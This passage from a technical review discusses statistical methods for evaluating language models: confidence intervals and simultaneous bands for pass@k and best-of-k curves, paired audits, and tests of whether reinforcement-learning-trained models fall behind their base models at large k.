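When every question's estimate is 0 or 1, the Wilson interval is a better choice. It includes every population success rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from that population rate instead of from the observed score. For 29 out of 30, it runs from 83.3% to 99.4%. The rule for a run of failures also applies to a run of successes, so a population success rate below 90.5% would produce 30 out of 30 less than 5% of the time.

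### The Bayesian proposal

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar et al., 2025) proposes ranking models by a Bayesian estimate of their average success probability instead of by pass@k. The estimate starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what is known before the data come in, and updates it with the results. The default prior treats every success probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After c successes in n samples, the estimate for a question is p̃ = (c + 1)/(n + 2), with variance p̃(1 − p̃)/(n + 3). The model's score is the average of these estimates over the m questions, and its variance is the sum of their variances divided by m².

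One advantage is that the method never assigns a question zero uncertainty. For example, with no successes in 80 samples, the estimated success probability is 1.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. The method also extends to answers with several grades, such as correct, partly correct and badly formatted.

Hariri and colleagues ranked 11 models on four sets of competition mathematics questions. They counted how many samples per question each ranking method needed to settle into the order given by all 80 samples. On the HMMT 2025 questions, their method needed 44 on average, compared with about 70 for the best version of pass@k. On BrUMO 2025, the figures were 27 and 49. On AIME 2025, 80 samples were not always enough for their method either.

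The comparison favours Hariri and colleagues' Bayesian method, because the reference order came from average accuracy over the 80 samples. They prove that, with their default prior, the Bayesian ranking is always identical to the ranking by average accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that pass@1 predicts the final pass@1 ranking better than pass@8 does, but not that pass@8 is a bad measure of success in eight attempts. If two models' pass@k curves cross between k = 1 and k = 8, the pass@1 and pass@8 rankings should differ however many samples there are.

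The Bayesian intervals describe only the questions in the benchmark. For 30 questions of evenly spread difficulty with 80 samples each, the Bayesian formula gives a margin of about ±1.6 points, while the margin for the wider population of questions is about ±10.5. A reader who mistook the first for the second would be far too confident that a small lead would hold on new questions.

Their advice to declare a winner only when the two models' intervals do not overlap is too cautious. Two intervals with margins of ±1.6 points stop overlapping when the estimates differ by 3.2 points, but the margin for the difference between two independent estimates is only √2 × 1.6, or about 2.3 points.

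A Bayesian interval for pass@k requires a more careful choice of prior than one for average accuracy. The default prior, which treats all success probabilities as equally likely, is almost harmless for average accuracy, but at large k it can determine the result on the hardest questions. If a question has no successes in n samples, this prior gives an expected pass@k of k/(n + k + 1). With n = k = 1,024, that is about 50%, so the model would get half credit for every question it had never solved.

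Hariri and colleagues also suggest using earlier results as the prior, for example a base model's answers when evaluating its fine-tuned version. In their simulations, this improved rankings when there were few new samples, but too much prior data made the rankings worse. A base-model prior would be a poor choice for measuring what training changed, because it pulls the fine-tuned model's estimates towards those of the base model.

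## Confidence bands for the whole curve

People often choose k by finding the highest point on a best-of-k curve, or the place where the curve levels off, and then report the accuracy there. A confidence interval that is valid for a k chosen in advance is not guaranteed to have its stated coverage when k is chosen this way.

### Why choosing k from the curve breaks the interval

The highest point on a measured curve is high partly because noise raised it. Suppose a model has the same true accuracy at 20 values of k, and a researcher estimates each one from separate samples. Any single 95% interval has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above the true value, but the interval around the highest estimate has a 40% chance (1 − 0.975^20). Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) describes how it arises both in choosing the best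 medical treatment and in choosing the best model on a benchmark.

The effect is smaller on a real best-of-k curve because neighbouring points share samples. The best of 64 samples is among the first 32 half the time, and the points at k = 32 and k = 64 then use the same answer. Their errors therefore tend to go in the same direction.

Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, measured how often an upper limit on the error rate fails when the number of majority votes is chosen from the data. In each trial, they picked 150 GSM8K questions at random, chose the number of votes that made the fewest errors on them, and calculated a limit that should fail 5% of the time. On the remaining questions, the error rate exceeded the limit in 8.7% of trials for one model and 8.1% for the other. For a setting fixed in advance, the limit failed between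 4% and 7% of the time on average. When the choice also covered prompts, temperatures and stopping rules, it failed about 22% of the time.

Li and Long's own limit, which accounts for the choice, held in all 12,000 trials, but it is loose. In a larger test with 659 questions, GPT-4.1-mini had an error rate of 3.9% on new questions, and the limit guaranteed only that the rate was below 10.9%.

### What a simultaneous band allows

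A simultaneous 95% band is a set of intervals, one for each k, that contains the entire true curve in at least 95% of repeated studies. When the band contains the whole curve, it contains the true value at every k, so the researcher can choose which k to report after looking at the data.

In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) built confidence bands for the whole of a related curve, the best score after trying k settings of a training procedure. If one trial scores at most y with probability F(y), the best of k independent trials scores at most y with probability F(y)^k. A band for F therefore gives a band for every k at once. They also found that ordinary bootstrap intervals from 50 trials contained the true value much less often as k grew.

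Pass@k has a similar shortcut, which Sarkar and Baichoo describe. The researcher picks a question at random from the benchmark, samples until an answer is correct, and records how many samples that took. Pass@k is the probability that this number is at most k, so the whole curve is a single cumulative distribution. A standard inequality gives every point on it the same margin,

√(log(2/δ) / (2R)),

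where R is the number of repetitions and δ is the permitted chance of error. About 1,900 repetitions give a margin of ±1/32, or 3.1 percentage points, at 95% confidence.

The shortcut does not work for selected best-of-k, since the highest-scoring answer can be wrong even when another of the k answers is correct. But once a researcher has a band for that curve, they can use it to make several decisions. Here is an invented example.

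| k | lower limit | upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

A single sample cannot be the best choice, because its accuracy is at most 0.66 and k = 16 achieves at least 0.71. The band does not rule out any of the other values. No other k can beat k = 16 by more than 5 points (0.76 − 0.71). Choosing k = 4 could lose up to 9 points compared with the best k, which someone might accept for a quarter of the computation. In general, the k with the highest lower limit is never worse than the best k by more than the full width of the band.

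Bands can also be used to compare two systems. If one system's lower limit at some k is above the other's upper limit, the first system is better at that k. Two 95% bands both contain their true curves at least 90% of the time.

When the difference is small, a paired comparison can detect it with far fewer questions than checking whether separate intervals overlap. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, Li and Long needed 935 questions to show by paired comparison that voting over nine answers beat a single answer. They estimated that the separate intervals would not stop overlapping until about 21,000 questions. A band on the difference between the curves is therefore better for comparing a trained model with its base, and Yang constructs one.

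A confidence band over k remains valid when someone picks k after seeing the results but, as Fitas points out, not when they also switch to a different model or selector. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses the choice among prompts and programs by repeatedly splitting the questions, using one part to choose and the other to measure.

### Variation that a fixed list removes

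Simultaneous bands can require a lot of computation. Sarkar and Baichoo give an example with 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Drawing 64 samples for each question, 6,400 in all, gives an unbiased estimate at every k up to 64. A standard design that guarantees a margin of ±1/32 at all 64 values of k needs 192,000 samples, 30 times as many.

Much of that cost comes from variation between questions, which matters for a wider population but not for a fixed list. The standard design treats each outcome as a coin flip whose probability is the benchmark's average accuracy, θ. The variance of such a flip has two parts:

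θ(1 − θ) = average of p(1 − p) over the questions + variance of p between questions,

where p is the probability that the selected answer to a given question is correct. Suppose the selected answer is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. Then θ is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, all of it between questions. Asking each question once gives the exact accuracy for the list, while asking randomly chosen questions gives a noisy estimate.

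Sarkar and Baichoo found that, in a typical set of stored answers, about three quarters of the variance at k = 64 came from choosing questions at random. Asking every question equally often removes this variance from the estimate, but the interval must also account for the reduction. When they kept the usual binomial interval, asking questions equally often took as much sampling as choosing them at random, because that interval depends only on the total number of successes.

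### The paired audit

Their solution, the paired audit, measures the remaining noise by answering every question twice. Call a series of fresh samples on one question a run, and let K be the largest k on the curve. The procedure repeats these steps:

1. Draw two runs for every question and find the highest-scoring answer among the first k samples of each, for every k.
2. For each k, count the correct selected answers, T, and the questions on which one run succeeds and the other fails, D.
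3. Update the interval at each k, and retire that k once its margin is small enough.
4. Draw the next pair of runs only up to the largest k that is still open.

If the system answers a question correctly with probability p, two runs on that question disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance within the question. The researcher can therefore measure the noise from how often runs disagree, without estimating p for each question. Differences in difficulty don't inflate this estimate, because questions that the system always gets right or always gets wrong produce no disagreement.

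For m questions, the interval after several pairs of runs, numbered j, is

Σ λ_j T_j / (2m Σ λ_j) ± [Σ ψ(λ_j) D_j + log(2K/α)] / (2m Σ λ_j),

where ψ(λ) = −log(1 − λ) − λ. The centre is a weighted share of successes. The margin grows with the number of disagreements and with the logarithm of K, which is the price of covering every k. For a 95% band, α is 0.0475. The remaining 0.0025 pays for a binomial interval at a fixed final round, so the procedure always ends.

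The researcher sets the weight λ_j, between 0 and 1, before drawing each pair. A large weight reduces the logarithmic term but increases the penalty for disagreements. Sarkar and Baichoo use the weight ε/(ε + v), capped below 1, where ε is the desired margin and v is half the disagreement rate so far.

The formula rests on an inequality for two outcomes A and B on the same question, each 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The quantity

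exp[λ(A + B − 2p) − ψ(λ)(A − B)²]

is at most 1 on average. Multiplying it over all questions and pairs gives a running product that also averages at most 1. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that this product ever reaches 2K/α is at most α/(2K). Each k has one such product for overestimates and another for underestimates, which makes 2K in total, so the chance that any of them reaches the threshold is at most α. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the interval. Because the bound holds over all rounds, the researcher can look after every pair and stop as soon as the band is narrow enough.

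Suppose there are 100 questions, K = 64, the target is ±1/32, and the runs disagree on 10% of the questions. Then v is 0.05 and λ is about 0.385. After six pairs there have been 60 disagreements, and the margin is (0.101 × 60 + 7.90)/(1,200 × 0.385) = 0.030, which is within the target. If the runs disagreed on half of the questions, it would take 22 pairs to reach the target.

Retiring values of k saves further samples because the large values, which need long runs, can be retired early. As k grows, the selected answer to many questions becomes reliably right or reliably wrong, which is why large values can be retired sooner. In one audit of 250 MATH500 questions, only the smallest values had not been retired after four pairs of runs. The audit ended after six pairs with 127,500 samples, about a third fewer than six pairs of full-length runs would have used.

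### Tests on 185 pools of stored answers

Sarkar and Baichoo tested the method on stored answers from two Llama-3.1 models to questions from GPQA, MATH500, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Each question had 100 answers, and each set of answers was scored by 19 to 27 reward models and other verifiers. A pool is one set of answers with the scores from one scorer. They tuned the method on half of the questions and tested it on 185 pools from the other half. Since each audit drew from a known collection of answers, they could calculate the true curve and identify every case where the band missed it.

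The table compares the number of samples with that of the cheapest of three other valid methods, chosen separately for each pool with hindsight.

| largest k | samples relative to the cheapest alternative (median) | pools on which the paired audit was cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.74 | 175 of 185 |
| 256 | 0.66 | 175 of 185 |
| 1,024 | 0.53 | 173 of 185 |

Drawing 1,024 samples from a pool of only 100 answers per question repeats the same answers many times, so that pool is not a realistic test of large k. But on another pool, which had 4,000 answers per question, the paired audit used an even smaller share of the alternative's samples. That share fell from 0.46 at K = 64 to 0.33 at K = 1,024.

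The audit needed more samples than a fixed design on ten pools at K = 64. In those pools, more of the variance lay within questions (a median of 45%, compared with 24% in the others), so visiting each question equally often could remove less of it. The audit also needed more samples on every pool when the target was a looser margin of ±1/16, because it must complete two full rounds before it can save any samples, and at that precision two rounds already take more than the fixed design. For a margin of ±1/64, it needed fewer samples on 179 pools and typically about half as many.

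The paired audit's bands contained the true curve in all 3,255 runs, including runs on 32 further pools from sources that Sarkar and Baichoo had used during development. The audit's permitted error rate is 5%, so its bands are probably wider than necessary. An ordinary bootstrap band, which resampled answers within each question, missed the true curve in 58 of 925 runs, or 6.3%. This is weak evidence that the bootstrap fails in this setting, because the rate is only slightly above 5% and the runs reused the same pools. The stronger reason to prefer the audit is that its coverage is guaranteed for any set of independent samples.

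The true curves in these pools were mostly flat. Half of them came within 1/32 of their best value by k = 10. No curve was more than 1/32 below its peak at k = 64, so any over-optimization up to that point was small. A band of ±1/32 can often show that k = 10 is nearly as good as the best k, but it will rarely identify the best k exactly.

### A new study of 100 questions

Sarkar and Baichoo then ran a study with newly generated answers. They chose 100 MMLU-Pro questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering, and fixed the procedure before generating any of the answers used in the evaluation. The model gpt-6-luna answered at temperature 1, and the selector picked the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. They ran every audit on three separate streams of samples, and used a further 409,448 samples to compute reference curves precise enough to check the bands.

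| | accuracy at k = 1 | accuracy at k = 64 | samples for a ±1/32 band |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 0.736 | 0.960 | 49,067 |
| selected best-of-k | 0.736 | 0.767 | 79,133 |
| majority voting | 0.736 | 0.787 | 49,067 |

The paired audit produced the best-of-k band, which cost $1.91 to generate, compared with $4.61 for the 192,000 samples of the fixed design. For the other two curves, the cheaper option was a variant that averages over all groups of k samples within a run or, for voting, over a random selection of those groups. All the bands contained the reference curves at every k.

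The log-probability selector recovered about 14% of the possible gain, and voting recovered about 23%. In every stream, the pass@k band at k = 64 was at least 12.5 points above the best-of-k band, so the gap between coverage and selection on these questions is far too large to be sampling noise.

But much of that coverage may be luck, because MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, and 64 random guesses among ten include the right one 99.9% of the time.

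The best-of-k band is also too wide to confirm that selection helped. The reference curve rises by 3.1 points between k = 1 and k = 64, which is about the band's margin at each of those values of k. The much larger reference sample supports the gain, but someone who had only the audit would need a narrower band or a direct comparison of the two values of k.

Before generating the evaluation answers, Sarkar and Baichoo had fitted a formula for the audit's cost to the stored pools:

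samples ≈ 2.16·K·m + 15.1·K/ε + 12.9·S/ε².

Here S is a sum over sample positions, and each term is the largest within-question variance at any k from that position on. With S = 2.57, the formula predicted 78,656 samples, within 0.6% of the actual number. The close match was partly luck, since uncertainty about S alone gave a range of roughly 69,000 to 89,000 samples. S was also calculated from the reference samples, while someone planning a new study would have to estimate it from a pilot.

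### What the band says about other questions

Like any interval for a fixed list, the band describes only these 100 questions, with this model, prompt, temperature and selector. If the questions are a random sample from a population, Sarkar and Baichoo show that adding

√(log(2K/α) / (2m))

to the margin gives a band for the whole population. For 100 questions, K = 64 and α = 0.05, the addition is 19.8 points, which makes the total margin about ±23 points. Reducing the addition to 3.1 points would take about 4,000 questions. This formula is cautious because it assumes nothing about how the questions differ. Methods that estimate the variation from the data, as Yang's does, give narrower bands but are only approximately valid.

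### Checking fewer answers

Sometimes drawing samples is cheap and checking them is expensive, for example when an expert has to read each answer. Fitas shows how one set of checked answers can serve every k. Let u be an answer's rank by selector score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let f(u) be the probability that an answer of that rank is correct. Since the winner of k samples has rank density k·u^(k−1), the accuracy of the selected answer is

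∫₀¹ k·u^(k−1) · f(u) du.

The best-of-k result depends on the same function f at every k, and only the weight given to each rank changes. At k = 100, about 63% of selected answers come from the top 1% of scores. If a researcher checks 500 randomly chosen answers, only about five will be in that range.

Fitas instead checks answers from each rank at a rate proportional to the rank's largest weight for any k on the curve. Dividing each result by that rate keeps the estimates unbiased. For k up to 100, no checked answer then counts more than 2.7 times as much as it would in a simple average, compared with up to 100 times under random checking.

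Fitas tested this on programs that two Llama models had written for 82 HumanEval+ tasks, with 100 programs per task and 500 checks in total. The error measure was the 95th percentile, across repetitions, of the largest error anywhere between k = 1 and k = 100. It fell from 14.3 to 6.0 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 7.9 to 4.8 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. The guaranteed bands were still wide. For the smaller model, their full width at the widest point fell from 83 to 24 points.

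The number of checks needed for a given average error grows with the logarithm of the largest k, while the number of samples grows in proportion to the largest k itself. Extending a curve from k = 100 to k = 10,000 therefore takes less than twice as many checks but 100 times as many samples. Each tenfold increase in k makes a rarer group of top-scoring answers important, and a modest number of checks covers each group. But an answer in the top 0.01% appears only once in 10,000 samples on average, however carefully the checks are chosen.

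This design requires knowing the score distribution in advance, which was possible in the test because all 8,200 programs already had scores. When the distribution is unknown, a researcher can go through each run in order and check an answer only when it scores higher than every earlier one. If there are no ties, the k-th sample has a 1/k probability of needing a check, so a run of 100 needs about five. Sarkar and Baichoo use the same rule in the paired audit. Their best-of-k band for MMLU-Pro needed 6,160 checks for 79,133 samples, but these covered only 256 different answers because many samples chose the same option.

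## Whether the trained model really falls behind at large k

The evidence for most published crossovers is a plot of two curves crossing, at best with a separate error bar at each k. Yang tested whether such crossings could be sampling noise, then looked for the cause of those that were not.

### Testing for a crossover

Let D(k) be the trained model's pass@k minus the base model's on the same population of questions. Yang estimates D(k) and its standard error with a paired comparison on m questions.

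Yang's dominance test starts by assuming that the trained model is at least as good as its base at every k up to some maximum. At each k, Yang divides the estimate of D(k) by its standard error, and takes the lowest of these ratios. If that ratio is too low to be plausibly due to noise, the trained model is worse at some k. This doesn't establish a crossover, because a model that is worse at every k would also fail the test.

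Yang counts a crossover only if the simultaneous 95% band for D(k) lies entirely above zero at one k and entirely below zero at a larger k. The band also bounds the k at which the trained model first falls behind. The table shows part of the band, computed on 1,060 competition problems, for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with reinforcement learning.

| k | D(k), in percentage points | 95% simultaneous band |
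|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7.60 | +6.55 to +8.64 |
| 10 | +1.04 | +0.10 to +1.98 |
| 16 | +0.38 | −0.60 to +1.36 |
| 48 | −0.94 | −2.11 to +0.23 |
| 61 | −1.23 | −2.46 to −0.01 |
| 128 | −1.98 | −3.59 to −0.37 |

The band is above zero from k = 1 to 10 and below zero from k = 61 on, so the trained model first falls behind somewhere between k = 11 and k = 61.

Yang sets the width of the band with a bootstrap. Each question i gets a random multiplier g_i from a standard normal distribution. If d_i(k) is the difference between the models on question i, the simulated error at k is

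(1/m) · Σ g_i · [d_i(k) − average difference at k].

Yang repeats this 4,000 times, each time recording the largest error at any k, in standard errors. The band must be wide enough to contain 95% of these largest errors.

Each question keeps the same multiplier at every k, which preserves the correlation between errors at neighbouring points. For DeepScaleR, the band extends about 2.55 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for an interval at a single k. If the errors at all 128 values of k were independent, it would have to extend about 3.54 standard errors. Bonferroni, a standard correction that ignores the correlation between neighbouring points, would have detected the loss in one of Yang's simulated comparisons 11% of the time, compared with 22% for the shared multipliers.

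### Nine public models

Yang first tested nine public models on 500 questions from MATH-500 and 500 from DeepScaleR's training data, with token limits between 3,000 and 16,000. Four of the models were the trained models that Yue and colleagues had compared with Qwen2.5 and Llama base models. The table shows the six models whose estimated curves crossed those of their base models. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this unfavourable to the trained model if it were never really behind its base.

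| trained model | first k at which the estimate is below the base | p-value of the dominance test | band supports a crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Yue and colleagues) | 25 | 0.017 | narrowly |
| Qwen2.5-14B (Yue and colleagues) | 34 | 0.15 | no |
| Qwen2.5-32B (Yue and colleagues) | 34 | 0.050 | no |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Yue and colleagues) | 74 | 0.41 | no |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 27 | 0.029 | no |
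| ProRL-1.5B | 56 | 0.20 | no |

Only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model met the band criterion, and its band dropped below zero at k = 114 by less than 0.1 percentage points. Running several tests raises the chance of at least one false alarm, so Yang applied Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. The threshold was therefore 0.0125 for the group of four models from Yue and colleagues and 0.01 for the group of five that included DeepScaleR, and none of the nine passed.

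These results do not show that the crossovers were noise, because 1,000 questions are too few to tell either way. In Yang's simulations, a study of this size would have detected ProRL's loss only 21% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would have taken about 8,000 questions. All four curves from Yue and colleagues' models also crossed in the same direction, though they were measured on the same questions.

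Adding questions would have helped much more than adding samples per question. Yang compared two ways of dividing about a million answers between DeepScaleR and its base model, using a test with a 1% threshold. The chance of detecting the loss was 88% with 4,000 questions and 128 samples per question from each model, but 49% with 1,000 questions and 512 samples.

### How the token limit changes the result

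An answer that reaches the token limit before its conclusion counts as wrong. Base models often write longer answers than their trained versions, so a tight limit can lower their scores more. Yang measured this for DeepScaleR and its base on the same 1,000 questions.

| token limit | base answers cut off | DeepScaleR answers cut off | D(1), in points | result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | no crossing |
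| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | visible crossing, not supported by the band |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | crossover supported, first loss between k = 9 and 33 |

More than half of DeepScaleR's 19-point lead at the lowest limit disappeared when the base model had room to finish its answers. The extra room also led to the crossover, because it let the base model complete some rare correct answers to hard questions.

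A token limit can also put the trained model at a disadvantage. On programming problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL both beat their base model at k = 1, and neither showed a supported loss at larger k. Yang then lowered the limit to 2,000 tokens, which cut off 50% of the base model's answers and 61% to 82% of the trained models' answers. At that limit, both trained models did worse than the base model at every k up to 64.

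Long answers do not explain every case. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78% of its answers within 8,000 tokens. Raising the limit to 32,000 hardly helped, because the model usually didn't stop at all. Two models trained from this base stayed far ahead of it at every k, but part of what they had learned was to finish their answers. The limit also can't explain the crossings for the three larger Qwen models in the first table, because their base models had at most 2% of their answers cut off.

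### A benchmark of 1,060 new questions

To reduce these issues, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems, removed any that appeared in DeepScaleR's training data, and raised the token limit to 32,768. Yang decided on the analysis before sampling and drew 128 answers per problem from each model.

| trained model | D(1), in points | D(128), in points | first loss, if supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | between k = 11 and 61 |
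| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | between k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | none |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | none |

Both 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their shared base model at large k, and both results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. This is the best evidence so far that such crossovers after RLVR are real. The losses are small, at 21 questions for DeepScaleR and 22 for ProRL.

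The limit still cut off 7.8% of the base model's answers and under 1% of the trained models'. Yang therefore recalculated the results, counting a share of the base model's failed, cut-off answers as correct. DeepScaleR's crossover remained supported until that share exceeded 83%. Above that, DeepScaleR fell even further behind at large k, but its lead at small k was no longer certain. On the 647 questions where the limit cut off at most 5% of either model's answers, the band still supported a crossover.

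AceReason was ahead of its base at every k up to 128, and the data support that lead through k = 33. Skywork's curve met its base's at large k, which could mean a small gain or a small loss. These results don't show that larger size keeps a trained model from falling behind its base, because the four models also differ in how their developers trained them. The 7-billion-parameter models might also fall behind at a larger k than Yang tested.

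### Questions of equal difficulty with different outcomes

The simplest explanation for a crossover is that training helps on easy questions and hurts on hard ones. If so, the trained model should solve questions about equally often when the base model solves them equally often.

Two problems from AIME 2024 show how badly this can fail. The base model solved each of them in 14 of 128 samples. ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 samples and the other in none. Yang split ProRL's samples into two halves and found 53 and 52 successes out of 64 on the first problem, and none in either half on the second.

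Yang applied the same idea to whole benchmarks. Yang estimated the typical success rate after training for questions with the same base success rate, then split the samples in half and measured each question's deviation from that typical rate in each half. If the deviations were only noise, they would not correlate between the halves, but for ProRL the correlation was 0.89. Yang found deviations beyond noise in all 20 datasets, which included programming problems and models from outside the Qwen family.

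A curve that bends very sharply could still fit such data, since the base model's success rates are only estimates. But for ProRL, the curve would need a slope of at least 5.9 somewhere, meaning that the trained model's success rate changes by at least 5.9 points for each point of change in the base model's rate. The steepest part of the curve Yang fitted had a slope of 2.8. The required slope also kept growing as Yang used more base samples, whereas a single smooth curve would have kept it bounded.

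This spread lowers pass@k even if the average success rate rises. For k of 2 or more, pass@k is a concave function of the success rate, so raising one question's success rate from 0.41 to 0.82 adds less to average pass@k than lowering another's from 0.41 to zero subtracts. The table shows average pass@k for the two AIME problems, and what it would be if ProRL solved both at its average rate of 0.41.

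| k | base model (0.11 on both) | ProRL (0.82 and 0) | both at 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 32 | 0.98 | 0.50 | above 0.99 |

On these two problems, the base model overtakes ProRL at k = 6. With the same average and no spread, it never would.

Yang repeated this thought experiment for the full benchmark with a model fitted to the data, replacing each question's trained success rate with the average for questions of equal base difficulty. ProRL's crossover disappeared, and DeepScaleR's moved from k = 23 to k = 51. The spread in trained success rates among such questions therefore accounts for all of ProRL's crossover and part of DeepScaleR's. Wang and colleagues had already suggested that RLVR pushes success rates apart. Yang also found that the base model's success rate on a question does not determine whether training raises or lowers it.

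### Questions locked onto a wrong answer

Yang calls a question locked if the base model solved it at least once and the trained model never did. On the new benchmark, DeepScaleR and ProRL each had 33 locked questions, or 3.1% of the total. In the controlled runs described below, the share was about 2%.

Yang concludes that training improves performance on hard questions on average and that the locked minority causes the loss. The outcomes for the hardest questions show that results vary a lot around this average.

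| base successes in 128 | questions | DeepScaleR: locked | DeepScaleR: improved | ProRL: locked | ProRL: improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 59% | 41% | 44% | 41% |
| 2 | 22 | 32% | 32% | 32% | 36% |
| 3 to 4 | 20 | 20% | 60% | 30% | 55% |
| 5 to 8 | 26 | 19% | 50% | 12% | 62% |

Training did not improve the success rate on most questions that the base model had solved only once or twice. The average across these questions still rose because some improved a great deal. Among questions that the base model solved once and the trained model still solved, the median success rate was seven times as high after training.

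Some questions are also locked only by chance. A model whose success rate stayed at 1 in 128 would fail all 128 attempts 37% of the time, not far below ProRL's 44% in the first row. Chance is a poor explanation further down the table, because a model with a success rate of 5 in 128 would fail every attempt less than 1% of the time. Yang also drew 4,096 more samples for each of 22 questions on which ProRL had locked in the earlier test at 16,000 tokens, and ProRL still had no success on 13 of them.

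Removing the locked questions eliminates every crossover, but at the largest k this follows from arithmetic. When k equals the number of samples, a question counts as solved if at least one sample succeeds. D(k) is then the number of newly solved questions minus the number of locked ones, divided by m. For DeepScaleR, that is (12 − 33)/1,060. Without the 33 locked questions, D(k) cannot be negative, regardless of why those questions were locked.

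The answers themselves are better evidence. Over 99% of DeepScaleR's answers to its locked questions ended normally with a final result, and Yang found none that the checker had wrongly rejected. On the typical locked question, one wrong answer made up 51% of the samples, compared with 32% on similarly hard questions that DeepScaleR could still solve. When the base model's most common answer was wrong, DeepScaleR settled on the same answer about half the time.

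One example problem is to find the volume left in a unit cube after removing every point within a distance of 3/5 of any corner, where distance is the sum of the distances along the three axes. Each corner region has a volume of 9/250, and subtracting eight of them gives 89/125. But neighbouring regions overlap slightly along the 12 edges, so this subtracts the overlaps twice, and the right answer is 179/250. The base model found it once in 128 samples. DeepScaleR answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 samples, and some of these solutions identify the overlap but then dismiss it.

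ProRL rarely reached the right answer even when given a correct start. For nine questions on which it was locked, Yang gave it the opening of a correct solution by the base model and let it continue 32 times. With the first 128 tokens, it never succeeded. It succeeded in 2.3% of attempts with 2,048 tokens and 17.2% with 4,096, but 32 of the 44 successes with 4,096 tokens came from one question.

Yang's theory offers a reason why some questions lock. In an idealized form of reinforcement learning, training raises each answer's probability to a power, multiplies the correct ones by a constant and rescales the total to 1. Suppose the power is 2 and the constant is 5, and the base model answers two questions correctly 10% of the time. On the first, all its errors are the same wrong answer, with probability 0.9. Training changes the success rate to

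5 × 0.1² / (5 × 0.1² + 0.9²) = 0.06.

On the second question, nine wrong answers have probability 0.1 each, and the success rate rises to 0.05/(0.05 + 9 × 0.01) = 0.36. Whether a question gets easier or harder can therefore depend on whether a single wrong answer is especially likely.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* offers a rival account that blames missed rare successes, in which the base model's success rate alone determines how training affects a question. Yang's results contradict this, though missed successes could still contribute to the spread. For DeepScaleR, however, the damage must have carried over from other questions, because none of the 1,060 problems was in its training data. Liu's model of strategies shared between questions allows such transfer, but it guarantees a crossover only under its two assumptions.

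### Controlled runs up to 4,096 samples

Public models differ in training data, method and duration. For a cleaner comparison, Yang trained five models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using the same pool of 8,000 problems. Four used GRPO for 100 updates. Three differed in the number of answers per group, and the fourth had a weaker penalty for moving away from the base model. The fifth used supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, which were available for 1,405 of the problems.

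Yang tested the models on 3,000 new problems, first drawing 256 samples per problem from each model. For each of the 700 problems that at least one model had solved eight times or fewer, Yang then drew another 4,096 samples from every model. The other 2,300 problems were easy enough to count as solved at larger k.

| training | estimate first below the base at | p-value of the dominance test | difference at k = 4,096, in questions | 95% band at k = 4,096, in points |
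|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | k = 214 | 0.043 | −10 | −0.97 to +0.30 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | k = 178 | 0.008 | −17 | −1.22 to +0.09 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | k = 234 | 0.045 | −16 | −1.21 to +0.14 |
| GRPO, weaker penalty | k = 216 | 0.075 | −14 | −1.10 to +0.17 |
| supervised fine-tuning | never | 1.00 | +24 | +0.23 to +1.37 |

The estimates for all four GRPO models fell below the base model's near k = 200 and stayed there up to k = 4,096. But only the model with groups of 8 met the band criterion, with a first loss between k = 95 and k = 791. At k = 4,096, all four bands include zero. The four comparisons also use the same base samples, so they are not independent.

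The result for supervised fine-tuning is firmer, because its band stays above zero at every k, although the fine-tuned model gained less at k = 1 (12 points, compared with 23 for GRPO with groups of 8). As with distillation, the model learned from solutions it did not write itself.

GRPO also reduced the variety of answers more than fine-tuning did. In an earlier test on 1,000 questions, the base model gave an average of 18 different final answers per question in 256 samples, the fine-tuned model about 9, and the GRPO models about 4. One question asked for the probability that Chebyshev's inequality guarantees, a bound that holds for any distribution. The base model gave the correct bound once in 256 samples and most often used a normal approximation. The fine-tuned model gave the correct bound 39 times. None of the four GRPO models gave it, and more than 80% of their answers used the normal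 approximation.

Yang also tried to predict the results at k = 4,096 from the first 256 samples. The predictions had the wrong sign for two of the five models, including the fine-tuned one. Questions with success rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 will both usually show no success in 256 samples. In 4,096 samples, the first has a 98% chance of at least one success and the second only 4%. A claim about a large k therefore needs about k samples per question.

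### What the results mean for the four views

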